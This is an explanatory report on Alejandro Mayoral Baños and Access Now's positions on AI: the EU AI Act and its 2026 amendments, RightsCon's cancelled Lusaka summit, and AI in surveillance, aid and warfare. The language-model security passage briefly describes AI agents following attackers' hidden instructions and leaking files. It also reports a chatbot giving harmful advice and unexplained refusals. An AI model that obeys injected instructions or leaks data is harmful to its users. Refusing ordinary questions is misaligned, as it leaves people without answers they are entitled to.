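# Alejandro Mayoral Baños and Access Now on AI and Human Rights

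## Who Mayoral Baños is and what he has said in his own name

Alejandro Mayoral Baños is a computer scientist and Indigenous-rights activist who grew up in Mexico and lives in Canada. Since October 2024 he has led Access Now, an international organisation that defends digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and equality in digital technology. Access Now lobbies governments and companies, runs a security helpline for activists and journalists, makes grants, and organises RightsCon, a large international summit on human rights and technology.

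Much of Access Now's work on AI starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and victims must have a remedy. The principles are not a treaty, so they bind companies only where a government writes them into law. Rights-based regulation is one way to do that. Legislators start from people's rights and forbid uses of a technology that are incompatible with them. The alternative is risk-based regulation, in which legislators sort uses by expected harm and set duties to match.

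Access Now's positions on AI law come mostly from its policy staff, and Mayoral Baños has said much less on the subject. His own record is mainly a doctoral dissertation that he finished three years before he took the job, one blog post, and remarks at conferences and in interviews.

### From Magtayaní to the Indigenous Friends app

In 2007 he founded Magtayaní, a grassroots group that works with Indigenous communities in Mexico, and in 2009 he registered it as a non-profit, according to the International Youth Foundation's *Alejandro Mayoral Baños*. During the Covid-19 pandemic the group took on a project using Pásame la Tarea ("pass me the homework"), an educational app it designed with its users. It planned to train 30 teachers in Chiapas and Veracruz and to use the app in three rural or Indigenous schools.

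By then he had moved to Canada, where he earned a master's degree and a doctorate at York University in Toronto. His official Access Now biography, *Alejandro Mayoral Baños*, describes him as Mixtec/mestizo (the Mixtec are an Indigenous people of Mexico) and his doctorate as emphasizing decolonial computing and Indigenous media.

In *Tech Anishinaabe Medicine Wheel*, Mayoral-Baños (2021) uses the scholar Mustafa Ali's term "decolonial computing" to discuss how people design a tool and who owns it. He distinguishes this from "digital decoloniality", which concerns what people do with a tool, whoever made it. On his account, campaigners who organised against the Dakota Access oil pipeline on commercial social media were taking decolonial action with tools that nobody had designed for that purpose. A community may also build and own its software without changing anything offline.

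His example is an app. In 2015, while working on his master's, he began talking with elders about the trouble Indigenous students in Toronto had finding one another and staying in touch with their cultures, according to Future of Good's *This social enterprise is building Indigenous ethical systems into digital tools*. Members of York's Centre for Aboriginal Student Services took part in the design, which he modelled on the protocols of the tipi, according to *Decolonizing Technology through a Tipi*. People who enter a tipi for a ceremony may not repeat outside what they hear there, and a social network built on that rule differs a good deal from Facebook. In the dissertation he describes writing such teachings into how users interact and into the app's terms of service.

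Deciding who should own the app was harder. Mayoral Baños legally owned it, and in 2017 he and others in the community considered handing distribution to York University. That would have been quick, but he would have remained the legal owner and the app would have had to become a commercial product. Instead, they set up a non-profit, the Indigenous Friends Association, which incorporated on 1 September 2017 and received all the copyrights, so he no longer had sole control of the app. Its first board had six members: four Indigenous people from Canada, Mayoral Baños as an Indigenous member from Mexico, and one non-Indigenous member. The board decided that Indigenous people in Canada must always hold the majority.

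Earlier versions of the app stored users' personal details on American cloud services. Mayoral-Baños considered hosting them at York but decided against it because the university's policies would then have governed access. On 2 March 2018 the association finished moving the database to the cloud service CloudA, which put the records under Canadian jurisdiction. It had also added a notice to the app's shared spaces warning that community members protect the traditional knowledge people post there. He acknowledges that the notice has no legal force.

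He is open about the project's limits. People still had to download the app from Apple's and Google's stores. The association approached other colleges and universities, but the institutions' procedures blocked a partnership in at least four cases. He also advises Indigenous communities to start with the big technology companies' products, learn the skills, and then build their own infrastructure. The project is good evidence that a designer can transfer legal control of a technology to the people who use it. It is harder to tell whether those people got a better app, since the testimony comes from him and his collaborators.

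### Succession and shared leadership

Brett Solomon, who co-founded Access Now in 2009, stepped down as executive director on 19 July 2024. The chief operating officer, Joe Steele, filled in until Mayoral Baños started on 1 October. Access Now announced that its board had chosen him unanimously. In the announcement, he said he wanted to steer changes in technology "in an ethical and sustainable direction" but did not mention AI.

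Geybulla was then co-chair of the board that appointed Mayoral Baños. She became co-executive director in January 2026, and Access Now announced the change on 24 February in *Strengthening the foundation*. In the full release, which the New Zealand site Scoop carried as *Strengthening The Foundation*, Access Now attributed the change to narrowing funds, rising authoritarianism and the need to spread the workload. Geybulla took the lead on "organizational impact" and was asked to strengthen the programmes. The release does not define Mayoral Baños's share of the work in the same way. In June 2026 the organisation's website still listed him as co-executive director alongside her, and no later change is known.

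### The six "black snakes"

On 16 January 2025, three and a half months into the job, he set out his view of the field in the Access Now post *Tackling the “black snakes” undermining digital rights worldwide*. The title comes from a Lakota and Dakota prophecy in which a black snake crosses the land and destroys the people, their way of life and their environment. Opponents of the Dakota Access pipeline, who also appear in his dissertation, made the image widely known by identifying the snake with the pipeline. In the post, he takes the image to mean that threats to land, culture and rights are connected, so nobody can deal with one alone, and he also reads it as a call to resist.

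His own six snakes are the shrinking resources of civil society, data colonialism, the loss of hard-won rights, war crimes and other atrocities, AI, and the climate cost of technology.

Data colonialism is the one that connects most directly with his earlier work. He argues that colonial powers took resources, labour and knowledge, and that today governments and large technology companies take human experience in the form of data, governments to watch and suppress people and companies for profit. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a company that copies someone's data leaves the original in place, unlike a settler who takes land. Most users have also clicked on something that says they agree. A defender of the idea would answer that the harm lies in who ends up with control and who collects the gains. The app project supports that answer better than the post does, because it shows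 that a different arrangement would involve a different owner, server and board, while the post offers no remedy of that kind.

The passage under the heading of AI is four sentences long. He warns that without "rights-based oversight" AI can perpetuate bias against marginalised groups, enable mass surveillance, and make critical decisions that nobody can inspect or answer for, and that authoritarian governments may use it to strengthen their hold on citizens. He calls for responsible development and for policies that protect human rights. Few people in the field would disagree with any of this, which limits its use as a guide to policy. He names no system, company or law, and does not say which uses he would forbid.

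AI also comes up in three of the other snakes, where he is a little more specific. He writes that biometric databases and AI-driven monitoring help governments enforce laws against LGBTQ+ people. He also writes, in a single sentence that names no system, that militaries have used AI to target airstrikes in Gaza. On the environment, he says that data centres, which now serve generative AI, use large amounts of power and water, and that the damage begins when minerals are mined and continues after the equipment becomes waste. He gives no figures, and he grants that digital tools also help people monitor the environment and use resources more sparingly.

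Across these remarks, he treats AI as worsening the older harms of discrimination, policing, war and extraction. He does not discuss advanced AI escaping human control. He does use the word "existential" in the post, but about the finances of non-profits, newsrooms and activists.

A few days later, on 22 January 2025, he talked about digital authoritarianism, data governance and AI on a Taiwanese podcast from Ghost Island Media (2025). The two resources he recommended there give some indication of where his interest in AI lies, since both apply the concerns of his dissertation to AI. One was the CARE Principles for Indigenous data, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The other was the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which works on how Indigenous communities might create their own AI models.

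By the end of the year he saw AI as a competitor for money. At the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona he described allies who openly say they no longer care about human rights. "They want national security, transnational repression, and AI innovation," he said, as quoted by Ortiz Pérez and Kay (2025) in *How Civil Society Is Fighting to Protect Digital Rights Amid Global Crisis*. (He presumably meant work against transnational repression, the practice of governments pursuing their critics abroad.) Ortiz Pérez and Kay add that local help desks have already disappeared in several regions. He is reporting what donors tell him and is in a good position to know, though he also has to raise money.

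### RightsCon from Toronto to Taipei

Most of his public work as a leader has been around RightsCon. He first attended as a guest, at the Toronto summit in May 2018. A friend on the organising side invited him two days beforehand to speak about Indigenous peoples and digital spaces, and he presented the Indigenous Friends Association. At the same summit, Amnesty International and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration, which applies the law of equality and non-discrimination to machine learning. It follows the pattern of the UN Guiding Principles, with duties for states, responsibilities for companies, and remedies for people harmed by a system. The declaration is part of Access Now's record on AI, but he joined the organisation six years later.

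Gladstone (2024), in *Meet Alejandro Mayoral Baños*, writes that he attended six summits before he became director and credits him with a significant increase in Indigenous participation through the working group he co-led. Nikki Gladstone, the director of RightsCon, now works under him, so her account is likely to be favorable.

His first RightsCon in charge ran in Taipei and online from 24 to 27 February 2025. APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, listed more than 550 sessions in 18 tracks, including one on AI and emerging technologies. Other tracks covered surveillance, conflict and humanitarian action, and business and human rights, all of which now involve AI. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reported that at the opening ceremony he declared solidarity with Alaa Abd El-Fattah, the Egyptian activist then in detention, who had given a keynote at the first RightsCon.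 RFK Human Rights' *Confronting the Digital Rights Crisis* quotes him naming "AI innovation at all costs", unchecked social media companies and "ineffective and inconsistent regulation" as pressures on the field.

That last complaint touched on a disagreement among attendees. Regulation was more prominent in Taipei than in earlier years, according to *A Dispatch from RightsCon* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Many participants worried whether governments would keep enforcing the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Others strongly opposed such laws, seeing them as a "tool of control" that governments present as protection. Both groups care about human rights but differ in what they expect of the state that will hold the new powers. An organisation that wants binding rules for AI in every region has to answer both groups.

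Concerns about funding overshadowed much of the week. The Trump administration was cutting 83% of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, and RFK Human Rights reported that leaders warned their organisations might soon cease to exist.

### How the Lusaka summit collapsed

The next RightsCon was to open in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, on 5 May 2026. The choice was a response to the 2023 summit in Costa Rica, where visa barriers had kept out hundreds of people, with Africans most affected. Zambia admits citizens of 167 countries without a visa, a key reason for the choice according to RightsCon (2025). The organisers also credited the country with a stable political context and a consistent record on civic freedoms, but noted considerable challenges in protecting human rights.

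Access Now's *A statement to our community* (1 May 2026) describes in detail what went wrong. The organisation expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online. (Its later posts give the figure as more than 5,000.) On 26 April the government endorsed the summit in a press release. The next day the Ministry of Technology and Science, Access Now's main partner, called to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese participants planned to attend in person. Soon afterwards immigration officers were telling arriving participants that the event was off.

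On 28 April, a public holiday, a senior official at the ministry told the organisers informally that the summit would not go ahead as planned, but could not explain why. State-owned media announced a postponement at 9:33 that evening. On 29 April the organisers went to the ministry for a meeting that never took place. They received their partner's first official written communication, a letter sent over WhatsApp, a few hours after the Ministry of Information and Media had publicly repeated the postponement. It asked for "comprehensive disclosure of critical information" about the topics on the programme, to ensure "full alignment with Zambia's national values". According to Access Now, several sources then told the organisers informally that the actual conditions were to moderate certain topics and exclude groups including the Taiwanese, both online and in person. The organisers refused and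 told participants not to travel.

Mayoral Baños was still in Canada, about to fly. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia*, he said diplomats had sent reassuring signals for two days, until the information ministry made its statement without notifying anyone at Access Now. He then concluded that the government was not acting in good faith. He called excluding the Taiwanese and moderating what speakers could say about the issue "a very clear red line".

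Zambia's technology minister gave a different explanation, reported by Semafor, that some invited speakers still lacked administrative and security clearance. Heard notes in *Censored in Lusaka* that the government has not confirmed any outside influence. Neither the Zambian government nor the Chinese embassy in Lusaka had answered a request for comment when Human Rights Watch published *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026), and no later Chinese reply has surfaced.

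The case for Chinese pressure therefore rests on a telephone call Gladstone took herself and on conditions given to the organisers orally. The letter, as Access Now quotes it, mentions neither China nor Taiwan. Still, the call came from a government ministry before there was any dispute to explain away, and the circumstances are consistent with Chinese pressure. China is a major investor in Zambian mining, and in the same weeks, according to Lingua Sinica's *China's Long Arm in Lusaka*, it pressed three countries to deny their airspace to Taiwan's president on his way to Eswatini. Taiwan's Cabinet, quoted by Taiwan News, treated the pressure as fact and called it an attempt to isolate the island.

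Chinese pressure may not be the whole explanation. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision* points to Zambia's own politics in an election year. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* notes that the Law Association of Zambia had condemned two laws in April 2025 as a threat to citizens' freedoms and the press. A government already uneasy about critics would have found it easier to give in to pressure. Access Now called the cancellation evidence of transnational repression. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) rejects that label but agrees that the cancellation serves the same ends by discouraging free expression and bullying activists.

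The immediate loss for people working on AI policy was a place to meet, since AI governance had been on the Lusaka agenda. Amnesty International regretted losing a space for coordination "at a time of explosive AI expansion", in one of more than a hundred statements that RightsCon collected. The organisers could not simply move more than 550 sessions online within days.

Choosing where to hold the next RightsCon is difficult. Human Rights Watch concluded that such events belong in countries whose governments openly embrace debate on human rights. But Gladstone told Hendrix that some possible hosts are out of reach for people who need visas, while others give in more easily to outside pressure. RightsCon had run into the first problem in Costa Rica and the second in Zambia. In the same interview, which did not touch on AI, Mayoral Baños proposed looking for allied governments that would support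 a host under pressure, and learning from the labour, land-rights and Indigenous movements. He described RightsCon more as a movement that its community owns than as a four-day event.

About 1,400 people answered a survey about what should follow. In July, RightsCon (2026) announced a series of smaller initiatives for the rest of the year, with direct support from the Internet Society and the Swedish aid agency Sida. The first was a 24-hour online summit on resilience, adaptation and movement building, starting on 22 September. According to the registration page (RightsCon, 2026), the summit offered more than 50 sessions, about a tenth of the Lusaka programme, and participants could choose how much to pay. The July plan also included an official presence at partners' events, but it did not name a host country for 2027.

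## Access Now's reading of the EU AI Act and its amendments

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the world's first comprehensive law on AI, and Access Now was arguing about it before a draft was published.

The Act regulates AI by level of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, or emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second level, if they meet duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Some of these systems are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as surgical robots (Annex I of the Act). Others serve a sensitive purpose, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan (Annex III). At the third level, companies mostly have to disclose their use of AI, for example by telling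 people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the lowest level and carries almost no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

### Rights or risks

In February 2021, two months before the Commission published its draft, three members of Access Now's policy staff argued in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* that the Commission was about to replace the protection of rights with risk mitigation, run by companies with an interest in selling the technology (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021). They wanted a law more like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people ask any company what data it holds on them, whether or not anyone considers the processing dangerous. Most of the protection people get from the AI Act depends on a system's risk level, and the company usually makes the first decision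 about which level applies.

Some critics of the Commission's plans had the opposite worry and wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now replied that the purpose of identifying risks is to protect rights, so keeping the high-risk list short should not be a goal in itself. It also wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever builds or uses a system. Daniel Leufer, one of the three authors, later argued in the law review article *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that moving away from the GDPR's approach weakens the Act's protection of human rights, and that other countries are likely to copy the model.

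There is a good case for the Commission's approach. Most AI systems pose little or no risk, and regulators have limited staff, so it makes sense to look at hiring software before spam filters. A right against discrimination helps a rejected applicant only if she can show that she was discriminated against, and the Commission notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. Duties to test the data and keep logs apply before anyone is rejected, and they produce the evidence she would need in court. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law stay in force alongside the Act. A risk-based law can also contain bans, as this one does.

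The two sides are closer than the slogan suggests, since both accept some bans and some duties on manufacturers. They disagree about who should classify a system, and about whether a low probability of violating someone's rights is a reason to leave a system unregulated. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, lend some support to Access Now's description of the law. They dispute the prevailing academic view that the EU's AI rules are fundamentally driven by rights, and the accompanying assumption that other countries that care about rights should follow Europe.

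### The verdict of March 2024

In June 2023, Access Now called the European Parliament's version of the AI Act "much-improved" and a victory for fundamental rights, though it noted that the surveillance bans did not protect migrants at the borders. Parliament then negotiated with the member states' governments, and Access Now considered the resulting text much weaker.

Parliament adopted the final text on 13 March 2024, more than six months before Mayoral Baños took over. The same day, Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) called it "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation" and blamed lobbying by industry and law enforcement. Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'* quoted Leufer as calling it "a failure from a human rights perspective and a victory for industry and police".

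The rules on biometrics include what critics call loopholes. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need authorisation first. The ban does not apply when they run similar software on recorded footage, and the system counts as high-risk. Emotion recognition is banned only in workplaces and schools, so police and border guards may still use it elsewhere. Employers may also use it for medical or safety reasons.

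The Act also lets police and migration authorities operate with more secrecy. It requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights and publish a summary. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) explains that police and migration authorities don't have to publish this summary, and that information about their systems is kept in a non-public database. People therefore cannot learn from the public register that one of these authorities uses a high-risk system. Caterina Rodelli, an EU policy analyst at Access Now, said the Act would entrench these authorities' "existing culture of impunity".

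In Access Now's reading, migrants fare worst under the Act. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes Access Now, objects in its statement *A dangerous precedent* that legislators failed to ban harmful uses of AI in migration and gave the EU's major databases until 2030 to comply. It adds that European companies may still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

A government could answer that some secrecy protects investigations and that supervisors can still see the closed part of the database. That is a fair reason to hide the details of a case, but a weak reason to hide that a police force uses a type of system at all. The critics' evidence is legal analysis, which establishes what the law allows police to do but not how often they do it, and the secrecy they complain of makes that hard to find out.

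### Defending the Act under Mayoral Baños

Access Now ended its 2024 statement by promising to push for the strongest possible implementation of the Act and of "the few rights-protecting tools it includes". Most of its work on the Act since Mayoral Baños arrived follows from that promise.

In Mayoral Baños's first months, two coalitions, one of them #ProtectNotSurveil, responded to a Commission consultation on how to apply the Act. Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* includes their joint statement, which calls for human rights and justice to be central to the Commission's guidelines. Such guidelines influence how broadly authorities interpret a ban.

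The larger dispute began on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Access Now had called the Act a failure but now had to defend it. Negotiators for Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and in June Access Now and eight other organisations asked legislators to vote it down. Their joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), calls the deal "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". EDRi (European Digital Rights) is a network to which Access Now belongs.

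The Access Now commentators named on the Act are Leufer, Rodelli and their colleagues. Access Now's list of AI publications includes no statement on the Act by Mayoral Baños. He may have addressed it elsewhere, such as at events the list doesn't cover, but no example is known.

### How the amendments affect one hiring tool

The dispute is over who classifies a system. For example, a firm might sell software that rearranges job applications into a standard format before a recruiter reads them. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the tool starts out as high-risk.

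Article 6(3) lets the firm decide that the tool is not high-risk if the tool poses no significant risk of harm and does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. This exception does not cover a tool that profiles applicants, for instance by scoring them on their likely performance. The firm must write down its reasoning before it sells the tool. Under Article 49(2), it must also register itself and the tool in a public EU database.

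The decision greatly benefits the firm, which then avoids the duties on data, logging and human oversight. An authority can overrule the firm, and can fine it for misclassifying the tool to avoid those duties, but only after someone notices the misclassification.

The Commission proposed to delete Article 49(2). Under the proposal, a firm would have kept its reasoning on file and shown it to an authority on request. In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to legislators to oppose the change. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), which announces the letter, warns that deletion could turn the Act into a form of self-regulation. It also cites the Commission's estimate of the benefit, about €100 per company.

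Access Now and its partners later explained in a joint paper that, without a register, authorities would not necessarily know which firms had exempted themselves, and so would not know whom to ask for the paperwork. A rejected applicant or a trade union would have had even less information.

The campaign largely worked. In the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators kept the registration duty and described it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed from the form the summary of why the firm considers the tool exempt and the list of countries where it is on the market. The joint paper objects to both cuts, but it slightly overstates the change when it says that the firm's reasons have disappeared from the public entry. The firm must still state which of the Article 6(3) conditions it relies on, as well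 as its name, the tool's name and the tool's purpose. A researcher in Spain could therefore learn from the register that the firm regards its product as preparatory work, but not why, or whether Spanish employers can buy it.

The Commission's case for simplification is weakest here. If deleting the whole entry would have saved a firm about €100, leaving out two answers saves less, and the firm still has to write down its reasoning.

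The new law postpones Article 6 to 2 December 2027. It gives no separate starting date for the duty to register under Article 49(2), but that duty depends on Article 6, so the firm probably has nothing to register yet.

### Is it a rollback?

Other parts of the deal are harder to judge, and the most important of these are the delays. Legislators postponed the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring, by 16 months (the joint paper gives 15), from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

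The European Commission, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, presented the deal as a way to make Europe more competitive while keeping the Act's benefits for safety and fundamental rights. The law gives more specific reasons, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Standards matter because the Act states many duties in general terms, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Duties that companies could not interpret and no authority could check would have protected few people in August 2026. The coalition replies that the Commission should have supplied guidance and money. This is reasonable advice, but guidance and money would hardly have produced the missing standards in time.

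The coalition has a better argument about what the delay allows. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the firm in the example first sold a high-risk tool in November 2027, it could keep selling that model after the duties begin without meeting them. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date gives companies 16 more months to use it. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

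The coalition also objects to several smaller changes:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must take measures to support staff in learning about it, with no guaranteed level. The stated reason is the burden on small firms.
- Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must request documents through market regulators. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.
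- More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The law allows this only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.
- AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to those rules by August 2028, but the coalition doubts that product-safety law will catch problems such as the monitoring of workers.

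Negotiators rejected a push to move all the regulated products out of the Act's main rules. They also kept the fundamental-rights assessments despite industry pressure to remove or replace them. However, users may now refer to a data protection assessment for parts of these assessments.

The law became stricter in two areas. First, the EU's AI Office can now inspect and fine companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The joint paper gives this little attention. Second, the law now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they try to make the material.

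The coalition agrees that these harms are severe but calls the ban rushed and fears that companies will also filter out lawful adult content. The exceptions for consent and for unrealistic images partly address that fear. The coalition's objection to the process is stronger, since the Act already had an annual review for adding bans and the Omnibus was supposed to be technical.

Some critics think the amendments did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act over-regulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and concludes that the EU only gained time. She and Access Now want opposite things from the law, but both see the delay as a central effect. "Rollback" fairly describes the delay, the shorter register entry and the weaker training duty, but it fits the package as a whole less well.

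### What applies in December 2026

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

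| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, including those on biometrics | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
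| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new ban has therefore just come into force, while a job applicant must wait another year for the high-risk safeguards.

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). On 4 September, Politico ran an article headlined "Hey EU, your new rules for ChatGPT don't cover chat", which Access Now lists among its news items on AI. The headline suggests a gap between the rules and what most people use ChatGPT for. The listing shows that Access Now thought the subject worth its readers' attention, but does not state the organisation's own position.

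## Access Now's evidence on AI in surveillance, aid and war

Access Now also reports on AI systems that governments, aid organisations and armies already use, mostly where the AI Act does not apply. Some of the evidence comes from its own research, but it relies on journalists and official statements for military systems, which it cannot inspect.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Biometric systems identify people by physical features such as their faces or irises. According to Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence*, Myanmar's military junta has been installing Chinese-made street cameras with facial recognition to intensify surveillance of the population.

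The basic argument for banning some uses of facial recognition, instead of waiting for the error rate to fall, is that accurate systems can also do harm. Better software would make cameras less likely to mistake a passer-by for a wanted protester, but it would also help the police find the protester sooner, and the cameras could still log where everyone else goes. Access Now takes the same position in Latin America, where it opposed efforts in Buenos Aires, Brasília and Uruguay to authorise facial recognition for public security.

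Myanmar is an easy case because few people want to help a junta. A police force that answers to the courts might use similar cameras to find a kidnapped child, and accuracy would then matter a great deal. Supporters of a ban can reply that the cameras would still be in place after a change of government.

Access Now also objects to some uses of biometrics in humanitarian aid. In a 2024 report, it called requiring biometrics from people with little or no recourse "an affront to human rights standards", according to Biometric Update. A refugee who must give an iris scan to receive food is hardly free to refuse, even if the scanner works well. Access Now added that no official report had demonstrated the value of biometrics in aid.

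### How AI gets into aid organisations

Giulio Coppi, Access Now's senior humanitarian officer, wrote that report and then studied how aid organisations acquire AI. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) is based on several months of desk research, two workshops and 70 interviews with people from aid organisations, public bodies, universities and companies. The German Foreign Office funded the study.

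He found that organisations usually start using AI without deciding to. Staff try chatbots on their own, and suppliers add AI features to software the organisations already use. Coppi cites a survey in which 93% of aid workers had tried AI tools but only 8% of organisations had integrated them. According to Tech Policy Press, the survey covered 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, and only 22% worked in organisations with formal AI policies. People who use AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, so 93% could be too high, but the gap between use and policy is wide.

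Aid organisations tend to choose software on price and check it once, when they buy it. Coppi's clearest example of the danger comes from outside humanitarian aid. A start-up called X2AI built Karim, a chatbot for displaced young people in Lebanon, which never got past the prototype stage. The company later renamed itself Cass and the chatbot Tessa, and the US National Eating Disorders Association adopted it. Tessa gave only pre-programmed answers at first, so a check at the time of purchase would have missed the later problem. After Cass upgraded it to generate its own answers, it gave some users potentially harmful advice, and the association shut it down. Cass says the contract allowed the upgrade, while the association says nobody told it about the change.

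In its summary of the study, *Buyer beware*, Access Now asks readers to imagine the same failure in a chatbot that people rely on during a war. The worry is reasonable, but such a case has not yet been documented.

Aid organisations also have little say over what a supplier does for its other customers. Microsoft provides cloud services and AI to much of the aid sector. Coppi writes that in 2025 an internal Microsoft review confirmed press reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used the company's cloud to store and process Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft then disabled some of the services it provided to the Israeli military.

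Coppi advises organisations to assume that any outside software may contain AI and to keep reviewing it after purchase. He considers open-source systems developed with trusted partners the safest option, but most organisations cannot afford them, especially since American aid funding collapsed. He also describes more careful projects, such as the International Rescue Committee's Signpost AI, which restricts its chatbots to vetted sources and publishes test reports. The study is more useful on purchasing than on the technology because Coppi deliberately does not judge whether particular tools are useful or lawful.

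### Three ways language models weaken security

In February 2026, Access Now published a three-part series on the security of language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each part covers one question that security specialists commonly ask: whether outsiders can see data (confidentiality), whether the data is correct (integrity) or whether people can access it when they need it (availability).

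On confidentiality, Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity* describes an exposed database at the Chinese company DeepSeek that contained users' chat histories, and browser extensions that promised "AI protection" but harvested the prompts and answers of eight million people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do not offer end-to-end encryption by default, so the companies that run them can usually read what people write. AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf. If an agent can read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages, it may follow an attacker's hidden instructions and pass the files on.

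The part on integrity concerns wrong answers, which Access Now calls "failed approximations". It reports that courts or opposing parties in the US found invented cases in more than 22 lawsuits within two months. Having a model consult a reliable database first reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. The part on availability describes a professor in Germany who changed a data setting in ChatGPT and lost two years of work. It also covers unexplained refusals to answer, such as those Google's Bard reportedly gave to questions about Israel and Palestine.

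These incidents don't show how often such failures occur. The series compares language models to "fancy auto-complete", which is a poor guide to what current models can do, but its case on security doesn't depend on the models being weak. A more capable agent can do more damage with someone's passwords, so the proposal to block agents from making irreversible changes to files is still sensible.

### The argument against AI in the kill chain

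On 15 June 2026, Access Now and Amnesty International released the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which they wrote together. It had more than 200 signatories by then, and the list grew to 137 organisations and 165 individuals. The individuals include dozens of people who work at Google or Google DeepMind, and Brett Solomon, Mayoral Baños's predecessor. In Access Now's press release, *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, three people speak for the organisation, including Marwa Fatafta, who calls AI "the new gunpowder". Mayoral Baños is not quoted there and did not sign the statement as an individual.

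The statement is about the kill chain, the military sequence of finding, tracking, selecting and attacking a target and then assessing the result. It covers software that recommends targets to people as well as weapons that act alone. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack, no matter how officers choose the target.

Suppose officers want to bomb a building they believe is a weapons store. The principle of distinction allows them to attack it only if it is a military objective. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify what the building is and to limit harm to civilians, including by their choice of weapon.

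These judgments take time, and the signatories argue that officers cannot make them properly when AI produces so many targets so quickly. Officers also tend to trust a computer's recommendations, a tendency known as automation bias. Their review can then shrink to accepting or rejecting a suggestion, which the signatories call "rubber-stamping".

Responsibility then becomes harder to assign. If a strike kills civilians, the officer can blame the software, while its developer can say that the officer made the decision. An investigator may be unable to determine who was responsible if nobody can reconstruct why the system recommended the target. The signatories conclude that, at present, neither a "human in the loop" nor guardrails built into a model can solve these problems.

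In the press release, Coppi says that AI is "just like any other system" and that companies should design it to protect civilians or not develop it at all. On his view, adequate testing and design could in principle make a system acceptable. This differs slightly from the statement, which rejects technical fixes for now.

### Tracing the evidence from Gaza and Iran

The signatories name Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems used in Gaza. They say the systems dilute human responsibility and may hide international crimes behind an appearance of objectivity. Most public knowledge of them comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which relied on intelligence officers as sources.

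According to +972, Lavender marked tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, often checking only that the target was male, though they knew the system made errors. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites this account as an example of automation bias.

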